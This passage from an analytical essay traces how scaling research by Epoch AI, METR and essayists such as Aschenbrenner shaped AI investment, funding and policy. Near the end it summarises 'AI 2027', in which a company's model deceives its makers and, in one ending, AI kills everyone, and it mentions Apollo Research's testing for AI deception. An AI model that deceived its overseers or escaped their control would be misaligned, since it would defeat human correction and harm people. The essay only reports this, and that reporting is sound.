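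2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. The value to society of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential".

He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

The logarithm in the first observation means that each additional unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, so an investor's return depends on how much more each unit is worth. If each unit multiplies the value by three, ten times the money buys only three times the value, and the investor soon loses money. With a multiplier of ten, value keeps pace with spending, and above ten, each dollar earns more as the budget grows. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes ten.

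The conclusion therefore rests almost entirely on the third observation, for which Altman gave no measurements. Scaling research supports the first, though not as he worded it, because the published laws describe loss. That research may still have made the third observation seem more credible, since readers who know that years of experiments support the first may not notice that none support the third.

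Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion without its co-founder arguing from scaling forecasts, which suggests that investors didn't need that argument. Ilya Sutskever, who had directed the scaling of OpenAI's language models, co-founded the company in June 2024. Its only planned product was a safe AI far more capable than people, and it intended to sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Between the two rounds, Sutskever told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to another age of discovery. In November 2025 he again told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was moving from scaling back to research, though now with big computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest their resources, whereas it is much harder to put money into research and know that something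 will come of it.

Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a scaling schedule, so a schedule is not necessary for raising that much. It had no revenue either, so investors were most likely backing the team, and above all Sutskever's reputation. But that reputation came partly from the success of scaling at OpenAI. The previous five years may also have convinced investors that AI was worth a large bet, even on a different method. In March 2025, SoftBank and others agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, more than thirteen times what Safe Superintelligence raised in both rounds together. A famous researcher may be enough to raise a few billion dollars, while the largest sums need a plan for spending them, and the simplest plan is to buy more compute.

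### Why safety laboratories say they need the money

Amodei gave Midha a practical argument for Anthropic's view that safety research needs large models. He thought that people who had worked on AI safety separately from AI development hadn't been very successful, and that the best solutions almost always involved AI itself. His main example was constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own outputs against a short list of written principles and training rewards the outputs that comply. He also cited interpretability, where powerful models can help researchers understand the parts of weaker ones. Both methods should improve as models become more capable.

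He acknowledged that interpretability findings often suggest ways to make models better or more efficient. He proposed that after each step in advancing a model's abilities, developers prove that it has certain safe properties before taking the next.

The defence has a consequence for fundraising that Amodei didn't discuss with Midha. If safety research needs the best models, and the cost of training them keeps rising steeply, then a safety laboratory must keep raising more money to continue its work. Few donors can pay on that scale, so it has to promise returns to investors who don't share its worries. Safety can be part of what it offers them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow its products or limit what it earns from its best models.

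Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down in the filing how much it would be willing to give up for safety, and reports that the company presented slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together. A month later, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so any promises it had made to investors still left room for a short pause.

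## Epoch AI's clients, funders and readers

AI companies gain when investors believe their forecasts, so investors have good reason to check those forecasts against figures from a source that isn't selling shares. Epoch AI supplies many such figures. It is a non-profit funded mainly by grants, most of them from a donor concerned about the risks of AI, but it also sells research to AI developers and investment firms. It publishes lists of its donors and clients, which show who was willing to pay for research on scaling.

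### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Epoch AI began with a database of AI models and the compute used to train them. It now also records results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits. In September 2025 Epoch AI (2025) added the revenue, funding, staff and computing costs of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page also covers chip sales. It estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, which would interest anyone considering buying Broadcom shares.

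The basic method for estimating training compute, an approximation from the 2020 scaling-law paper, counts six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 report, gives the figure as 4 × 10^25.

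The first estimate can be checked against the hardware. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so together they would have done about 10^26 operations at full speed. The first estimate implies that they ran at about 37% of full speed, close to the one-third that OpenAI usually assumed in its 2018 analysis. Chips always lose some time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

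Developers of the leading models now rarely publish parameter counts or the amount of training text. Researchers therefore estimate training compute from reports about the chips and the length of training, or from comparisons with similar models, which makes the estimates much less certain. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute this way, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### From AI strategy to neutrality

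Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, started collecting the data as a doctoral student in Scotland during the pandemic, after finding that nobody was studying trends in machine learning systematically. He and a group of volunteers published the results as the 2022 paper on compute trends, then sought money from philanthropic donors. According to *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), Sevilla followed the example of William Nordhaus, the economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, and wanted to give AI policy the same kind of foundation in evidence.

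When Epoch AI launched in 2022, it said it wanted to clarify when and how AI would become "transformative", meaning that it would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It hoped to inform grant-makers, policymakers and technical researchers, and did not mention investors. The announcement hardly mentioned safety either, apart from a footnote to an argument that the speed of AI progress matters for alignment research. But Epoch AI worked closely with Open Philanthropy, which funded a lot of safety research. Sevilla has since said that he helped start Epoch AI to get more evidence about AI and AI risk.

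Three years later, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he described a broader audience, writing that investors, governments and others need current figures on AI to make good decisions. He added that the staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for society, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It takes on projects that may speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding. He acknowledged that many of its projects may advance the technology, such as its work on scaling laws and on the obstacles to further scaling.

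Epoch AI is therefore a weaker example of safety-motivated research than the OpenAI team that wrote the 2020 paper, and it has become less motivated by safety over time. This change has probably made it more useful to investors, who might discount figures from a group campaigning to slow AI down. In a testimonial that Epoch AI (2026) published, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that people in Washington policy circles trust its work because they don't suspect it of motivated reasoning.

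### Who gives it money

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. Added up by donor, they come to about $50 million by October 2026.

| Donor | Total listed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $47.8 million | 2022–2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | January 2025 |
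| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 2024–2025 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | March 2023 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | December 2025 |

Schmidt Sciences also paid for a pilot project, for an undisclosed amount. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the total, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance programme, says in another testimonial that its AI grants depend heavily on timelines and that its timeline work often uses numbers from Epoch AI's reports. The largest donor therefore uses the research much as the founders intended in 2022.

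Two of the smaller donors also invest in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Aschenbrenner was already running an investment fund when he paid for a pilot of a new benchmark. Their gifts are too small a part of Epoch's budget to suggest that investors control its research.

Epoch AI also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It says that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. If AI grows quickly, both the shares and the demand for good information should rise. The shares also give Epoch AI a small financial interest in the industry it measures, and some of its figures could affect their price. Epoch AI discloses the holdings but not the amount, so readers can take this interest into account but can't judge how much it matters.

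### Who buys its research

The same page lists the organisations that have paid Epoch AI for research or advice, or worked with it on joint projects. They include most of the leading American developers and two well-known investment firms.

| Kind of client | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google DeepMind | A joint report, model evaluations and a test of its AI mathematician |
| Developer | OpenAI | The FrontierMath benchmark, an audit of its data and a program to check solutions to open problems |
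| Developer | xAI | Model evaluations |
| Developer | Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Investor | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in scaling reinforcement learning |
| Investor | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs | Consultations, 2025–2026 |
| Public body | EU AI Office | Technical consultations |
| Public body | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations |
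| Public body | UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Analysis of generations of AI chips |

Other clients include EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, which wanted forecasts of the power that AI training will need.

The developers mostly bought tests of what their models could do. They have private results from their own training runs, and presumably don't need an outside group to tell them how well scaling works. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, is more directly useful to a developer than a forecast, because researchers can measure progress against it. The project damaged Epoch AI's reputation for independence. At first, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked, and OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. Sevilla later called the lack of disclosure a mistake and promised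 to tell contributors in advance who was funding future benchmarks.

The investors bought something closer to a forecast. In 2025, Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment firm connected with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, paid for research on how reinforcement learning scales. There was no settled scaling law for that stage of training at the time. This is good evidence that at least one professional investor thought scaling research could help with its decisions. AIA Labs is the part of Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, that builds AI for investing, so its consultations with Epoch AI may have been about using AI as much as about buying shares in AI companies.

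We don't know whether either firm bought or sold anything as a result. A firm might pay for research and then decide not to invest, or use it to support a decision it had already made. The fees seem to have been modest. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, and the listed donations from that year total almost $10 million. Unless Epoch AI counted the two totals differently, clients supplied only a few hundred thousand dollars. An investment firm can easily spend that much on advice about a single large purchase.

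Epoch AI prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, and projects whose results it can publish. It insists on editorial independence and charges at least as much as commercial consultants, so that it doesn't unintentionally subsidise its clients. But investors can read its public databases for free, and philanthropic donors cover most of the cost of producing them. The databases probably benefit companies and investors more than any of its client work does, because any firm can use them.

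Epoch AI counted 987,000 active users of its website in 2025, more than four times as many as the year before, along with 10,300 newsletter subscribers and 107 notable mentions in the media and reports. The *Financial Times* and the US Federal Reserve cited its work, and its staff appeared on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These figures don't separate investors from students, journalists or officials.

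The ten testimonials in Epoch AI's report on that year come from a grant-maker, policy analysts, forecasters and technical researchers, and none comes from an investor. The only one from a developer is by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. He says a method the company developed with Epoch AI for comparing models that have taken different tests helps it understand its unreleased models and "supports a wide variety of decision-making". He doesn't say which decisions, or whether any concerned a budget. Epoch AI may have influenced investors indirectly, since Sevilla says "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" both rely heavily on its work, although he disagrees with their conclusions.

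### Could scaling continue to 2030?

Two of Epoch AI's reports address whether developers can keep increasing training compute at the same rate without running out of something they need. Anyone financing a data centre has to consider this question.

The 2024 report started from the trend in training compute, which was growing fourfold a year. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. The team then estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow by 2030.

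| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread across the US | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays as chips pass results to one another | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Power was the tightest limit. The team estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP from that of Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips and supporting equipment needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the team expected chips to do four times as much work for the same power, less precise arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long. These changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times as much as Llama, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts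 on average.

The team projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with ordinary computing using 60 and leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for training, it could put about 8 gigawatts into one run, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 45. The central estimate is only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts required.

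The chips looked easier to obtain. A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent, and the middle projection was that about 100 million would be available. Text was more of a problem. The team estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times as much as the largest known training set. A developer using all of it could sensibly make the model 30 times larger too, which would multiply the compute by 900, to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Larger runs would need images and video, or AI-generated text.

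The team said that whether anyone would pay for such a run was beyond the scope of the report, but it did discuss what might persuade them. It argued that if AI could replace human labour, investors could justify spending trillions of dollars to capture even part of the roughly $60 trillion paid to workers worldwide each year. The team thought that AI companies and their backers might be convinced if AI could work independently in the background, or if a new model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. (Anthropic alone now takes in most of that amount in a single quarter.) Epoch AI thus expected investors to respond to sales and working products, as the rival explanation of the boom says they did.

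Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, covered investment in more detail. It predicted that the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025. The computing clusters to train them would cost about $200 billion each, and the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts of power. Developers might use up the public supply of human-written text before 2027, but Epoch AI expected other kinds of data to make up the shortfall.

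The power estimate was higher in the second report than in the first, even though the training run was smaller. For the second report, the team extended the historical growth in power use instead of repeating the earlier calculation. Repeating that calculation with training runs that don't get longer gives 8 or 9 gigawatts for 10^29 FLOP, close to the new figure. By then, Epoch AI had seen reports that training of the leading models had settled at around two months. An investor who planned a power supply from the 2024 report could have been wrong by a factor of about three just because the report assumed that training runs would get longer.

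Epoch AI found that the revenue of AI laboratories was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 and match the investment required. Epoch AI also cited a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run could automate all work, and the best level of investment in AI soon exceeds a tenth of the world's output. Someone who believed the model would conclude that companies were investing far too little. But the result depends on the assumption about automation, and elsewhere in the report Epoch AI says that scaling trends can't predict when AI will be able to do every intellectual task.

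Google DeepMind, which pays for very large training runs, commissioned this forecast. That doesn't show that the forecast changed the company's spending, because a developer may also want such a report to inform governments or the public. Both reports also relied heavily on what the industry already believed. The first used forecasts from Goldman Sachs, the chipmakers TSMC and AMD, and electricity companies, and it cited press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were already planning a data centre called Stargate that might cost $100 billion. The second treated spending plans and Nvidia's share price as evidence that investment would continue. Investors who found these reports reassuring were therefore partly seeing their own expectations repeated. Epoch AI added a check on whether the plans were physically possible, which could matter a lot to someone who believed in AI but doubted that enough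 electricity would be available.

### METR's chart and the investors who follow it

Many investors would rather know what AI can do than how much compute goes into it, and they have turned to a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, with about 30 staff. METR has a clearer safety motive than Epoch AI. People from another AI safety group founded it in 2023, and Joel Becker, one of its researchers, told Latent Space that it studies AI's abilities to determine whether models pose catastrophic risks. Philanthropists provide most of its money. AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

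METR pays skilled programmers to do a set of software and AI research tasks and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as:

share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR found that the horizons of successive models had doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, horizons have doubled every three to four months, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star.

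The article describes the chart as an obsession of Wall Street investors, and says it may be only a slight exaggeration that the chart is "holding up the global stock market". It offers no evidence of particular purchases, and the dates suggest the chart did not start the boom. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page dates the first version to March 2025, two months after OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate plan. The chart could still have helped keep investors confident afterwards. In April 2026, Bloomberg's finance podcast *Odd Lots* devoted an episode to it, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, with Becker and METR's president, Chris Painter, as guests.

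An investor's own writing is better evidence. In *2026*, an essay for company founders, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital calls the performance of AI on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on", and cites METR. It says that AI can work reliably for about 30 minutes, and will manage tasks that take a person a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037, which is roughly what a seven-month doubling implies. A safety group's measurement therefore appears in an investor's advice to founders, which is to build products that carry out whole jobs instead of chatting with users.

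That supports the weak form of the claim, that research shifts money from one kind of AI to another. But Sequoia doesn't link a specific sum of money to the curve, and it had other sources. Sequoia thanks several people for reading drafts of the essay, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The firm had also watched programming tools improve in the weeks before it wrote the essay.

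In an article for METR (2026), one of the chart's main creators warns against this kind of extrapolation. He calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, because all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that long require people to work together. The measurements are also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. He still defends the long-run doubling time, because an error of that size matters little to a trend across such a wide range of task lengths.

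Several of his other points bear on revenue. Time horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. On one set of programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job was worth and how often a model succeeded at it. An investor who uses the chart to forecast sales is therefore assuming something METR has not tested, much as an investor in 2020 had to guess what a lower loss would be worth.

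Some critics reject the measurements themselves. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. METR acknowledges the first problem and has also published results less favorable to AI. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. By early 2026, METR estimated that the tools made programmers about 20% faster. In the article that The Star reprinted, METR's researchers told the *New York Times* that they weren't hoping for any particular result, and wanted policymakers and the public to learn what was happening in time to make good decisions.

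### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI to do people's jobs. Its eventual aim was to automate the whole economy. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, and Erdil was the lead author of the economic model that supported enormous investment in AI.

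Some people in effective altruism felt betrayed. They had thought of Epoch AI as part of the effort to make AI safe, and donors with that aim had funded the research on which Mechanize's three founders built their expertise and reputations. One critic asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent grants, and another wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch AI's benchmarks. Defenders replied that Epoch AI had promised forecasts and delivered them, and that the three had long been open about their doubts that AI was very dangerous. They added that many start-ups announce plans to automate work and fail.

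Sevilla made the argument more heated by saying that he supported faster AI development, partly because his older relatives might benefit. He had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, though he still worried that AI could concentrate power. He stressed that these were his own views and that he was staying at Epoch AI.

He gave his official answer that June in *What is Epoch?*, where he wrote that Epoch AI was not a company incubator but that it was natural for staff to leave and act on their beliefs. By his count, four people had left for Mechanize, including Besiroglu. He wrote that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there. He also pointed to Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, who had left to start Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people who use them.

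Besiroglu and Hobbhahn had helped build the same body of evidence, and both concluded that AI would matter enormously. Besiroglu went on to work on speeding up automation and Hobbhahn on detecting dangerous behaviour in AI, apparently because they disagreed about how risky AI was. Epoch AI's data can persuade a reader that AI is about to become far more capable, but contain very little about whether that would be safe.

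## Essays on AGI timelines that led to funds and calls to race

Epoch AI publishes trends and usually leaves readers to interpret them. A few essayists have used the same kind of evidence to predict what AI will be able to do, and sometimes when. Their readers have included investors and senior American politicians.

We can sometimes show that an essay influenced investment by tracing who read it and what they then invested in. Citation counts can't show this. But people mostly study the essays that became famous and rarely those that investors read and ignored, so we can learn little from a few striking cases about how often such essays influence investors. Timing also helps make an essay famous, because more people read a prediction of a boom once the boom has begun.

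### Gwern's essay on GPT-3

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, thought researchers had given GPT-3 remarkably little attention. He had expected the gains from scale to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its results still followed the predicted curve. He argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that models with trillions of parameters were within reach for $10 million to $100 million, which was cheap by business or government standards.

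He thought that Google's laboratories had the chips, money and people for this but lacked the vision, while OpenAI, like a start-up, was betting that it knew an important secret. He asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment" and invest aggressively, but thought it unlikely that many would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". An editorial note from October 2025 answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question about an arms race.

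The essay became well known among people who follow AI, but there is little evidence that it led to any particular investment. It may not have started the race either, since its readers could also see GPT-3, and later ChatGPT, for themselves.

Using OpenAI's equation, Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. He wrote "I don't know" in answer to his own question about what a model with that loss would be able to do, which an investor would also need to know.

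### How Aschenbrenner counted to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner was willing to answer that question. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak.

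In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays claiming that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was about to happen. That same month, Axios described him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). So from the start, he was concerned about safety and also had a financial interest in the forecast.

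He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He combined growth in compute and improvements in algorithms into a single quantity, "effective compute". A new algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold increase. He treated a third source of progress, "unhobbling", separately. This covers changes that help a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use software tools.

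| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, with a best guess of 100 |
| Unhobbling | Human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools | Chatbots become agents that work like remote staff |

Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold, roughly as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of that size made it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Hundreds of millions of such systems might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

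The increase in compute that he thought very likely, multiplied by his best guess for algorithmic improvement, gives only a 10,000-fold gain. To reach 100,000-fold, someone would have to build the larger computing cluster, at a cost of more than $100 billion, or algorithms would have to improve faster than he expected. His forecast therefore depended on how much investors would pay, as does any extension of the compute trend.

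By comparing models to schoolchildren, Aschenbrenner converted compute into useful work, which Gwern had declined to attempt. No scaling law supports this conversion, and Aschenbrenner himself called such comparisons difficult and flawed. But readers could easily imagine what a company might pay for a tireless researcher, even if they couldn't have drawn any conclusions from a loss of 1.24.

Aschenbrenner's numerical forecasts have held up well. He expected the computing used in the largest training run to grow by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^26 by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26. He forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Five technology companies alone have planned much more capital spending than that for the year, though not all of it is for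 AI. A review from May 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his forecasts of computing and energy more convincing than his political ones.

He predicted that a single cluster would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he expected growing AI revenue to attract the investment. He also wrote that companies were already discussing such sums, and that "every six months another zero is added to the boardroom plans". The essay therefore can't have given those companies the idea, though other investors may have learned of it there.

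Research by people worried about AI reached these investors through him. He took his compute figures from Epoch AI and cited the 2020 scaling-law paper. However, he thought people had noticed the benefits of scale before anyone fitted the scaling laws, which he called "just a formal measurement of this".

### The fund named after the essay

Aschenbrenner wrote that "barely anyone is pricing all this in". If he was right, investors who agreed with him could buy shares in the companies that would supply the boom before their prices rose. He founded a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, with Carl Shulman to do this. Both men have donated to Epoch AI. According to Residual Research's *The Fund That Read Its Own Essay*, the fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

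This is an unusually clear case of a timeline leading to an investment. It's less clear that the essay persuaded the backers, who knew the industry well and may have invested because of their confidence in Aschenbrenner himself.

Large investment managers in the United States must report their US-traded shares and some options every quarter. These filings leave out private companies and short positions (bets against a share made by borrowing and selling it). Managers report an option at the value of the shares it covers, which may be many times what the fund paid for it.

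The fund's reported total grew from $255 million to $13.7 billion in six quarters, according to *From $255M to $13.7B in 6 Quarters*. But *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of the March 2026 figure consisted of put options, which gain value when a share falls, on nearly every major AI chip company. Some of these may have been insurance for the fund's other holdings. Even so, someone who had read only the essay would hardly have guessed that its author would hold so many bets against chipmakers, because a forecast of enormous growth in computing isn't enough to tell which shares are cheap.

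By the end of June the reported total was about $20.2 billion, now mostly in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI股神”Leopold旗下基金最新持仓公布* (2026). *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund had gained more than 1,000% since it began. It did this partly with borrowed money, reportedly investing up to four dollars for each of its own. At that level, a 25% fall in prices wipes out everything the investors put in.

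Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, found that the largest AI holdings in the fund's March filing, including the cloud company CoreWeave and the memory-chip maker Micron, had each dropped more than 35% in July. Software companies that the fund had bet against, such as Adobe, rose. Banks demanded more collateral for their loans, and the fund had to sell its shares in public companies to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at a discount. Son reports that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion. Other reports put the earlier figure at little more than $20 billion, perhaps because they exclude borrowed money.

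*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but gained 88.5% for the year to September. These figures imply that it multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Someone who invested at the end of June would have lost about two-thirds of their money, even if they believed the same forecast as earlier investors.

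The fund's reported holdings fell 92%, to $1.58 billion at the end of September. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns against reading this as a retreat from AI. The fund still managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, and Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts its stake in Anthropic at about $5 billion. The fund had also bought more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company. The share price fell 58% in October, but Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* notes that the filing doesn't show whether the fund still held the shares then.

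Much of this money did not go to AI developers. When a fund buys existing shares, it pays the previous owner, and the company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. The money spent on the Anthropic stake would have paid for computing only to the extent that Anthropic itself sold the shares.

Aschenbrenner may have had more effect through people who copied him. Son says Aschenbrenner's online followers studied his fund's filings for clues about AI shares. When CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company, rose while most of its competitors fell, people on X attributed the rise to the larger holding reported in the fund's latest filing. *From $255M to $13.7B in 6 Quarters* calls this explanation speculation, and only a statistical test could distinguish an effect of the filing from the share's usual volatility.

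In November he explained his strategy to his investors in a letter of more than 160 pages, which forecast superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in 2028. According to an article for Tencent's news service, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), he expects 2027 to bring about as much progress as three years at the 2024 pace. One reason he gives investors is an estimate by METR, the safety group behind the time-horizon chart, that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because AI helps with the research.

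BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) quotes Aschenbrenner admitting that the summer had taught the firm "how wrong we could be". He still thought many of its predictions had come true. The fund could lose money even if those predictions were right, because its returns depended on share prices and borrowing as well as on the progress of AI. For the same reason, its earlier gains were weak evidence for his timeline.

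### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The essay also predicted that the United States would run a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" and Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and he thought the companies might work for the defence department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Before the project began, he expected people in Washington to be asking whether they needed "an AGI Manhattan Project".

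He said this claim was "not normative, but descriptive". A reader could still fairly take it as a recommendation, because he also argued that such a project was the only way. He thought that start-ups couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control a decisive weapon. He also feared that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period without stopping to make their systems safe.

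Five months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal. Congress created the Commission to advise it on the security effects of economic relations with China. Its top recommendation that year was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed giving long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and giving the project priority for supplies.

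Some influence is plausible. Ivanka Trump had publicly recommended the essay that September, and Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, credits Aschenbrenner with influence "from Silicon Valley to D.C." But no known public document shows that the commissioners took the idea from him. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already familiar, as Ryan Carey had used it in 2018 and Gwern had joked in 2020 about costs in thousandths of a Manhattan Project. Both proposals rely on contracts with private companies, but the American government buys most of its weapons that way.

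The Commission's recommendation included no arguments like Aschenbrenner's about securing the laboratories, controlling the weapon or slowing down for safety. If the commissioners did borrow from him, they adopted his call to race but omitted most of his reasons for wanting the government in charge.

The government has since also made commercial deals and loosened export controls, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes don't fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The national project he predicted isn't due until 2027 or 2028, but so far the essay is a poor example of a self-fulfilling forecast.

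### AI 2027 and its readers

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a much more explicit warning. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He and four co-authors describe a fictional American company that automates AI research during 2027, with China close behind. The company then finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, and its leaders must choose between slowing down and protecting their lead.

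"AI 2027" has an ending for each choice. In the "race" ending, the Americans carry on, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop to build a safer system and keep control of it, though a small group of people ends up with enormous power. "AI 2027" doesn't recommend either course in full, but the race ending is clearly meant as a warning.

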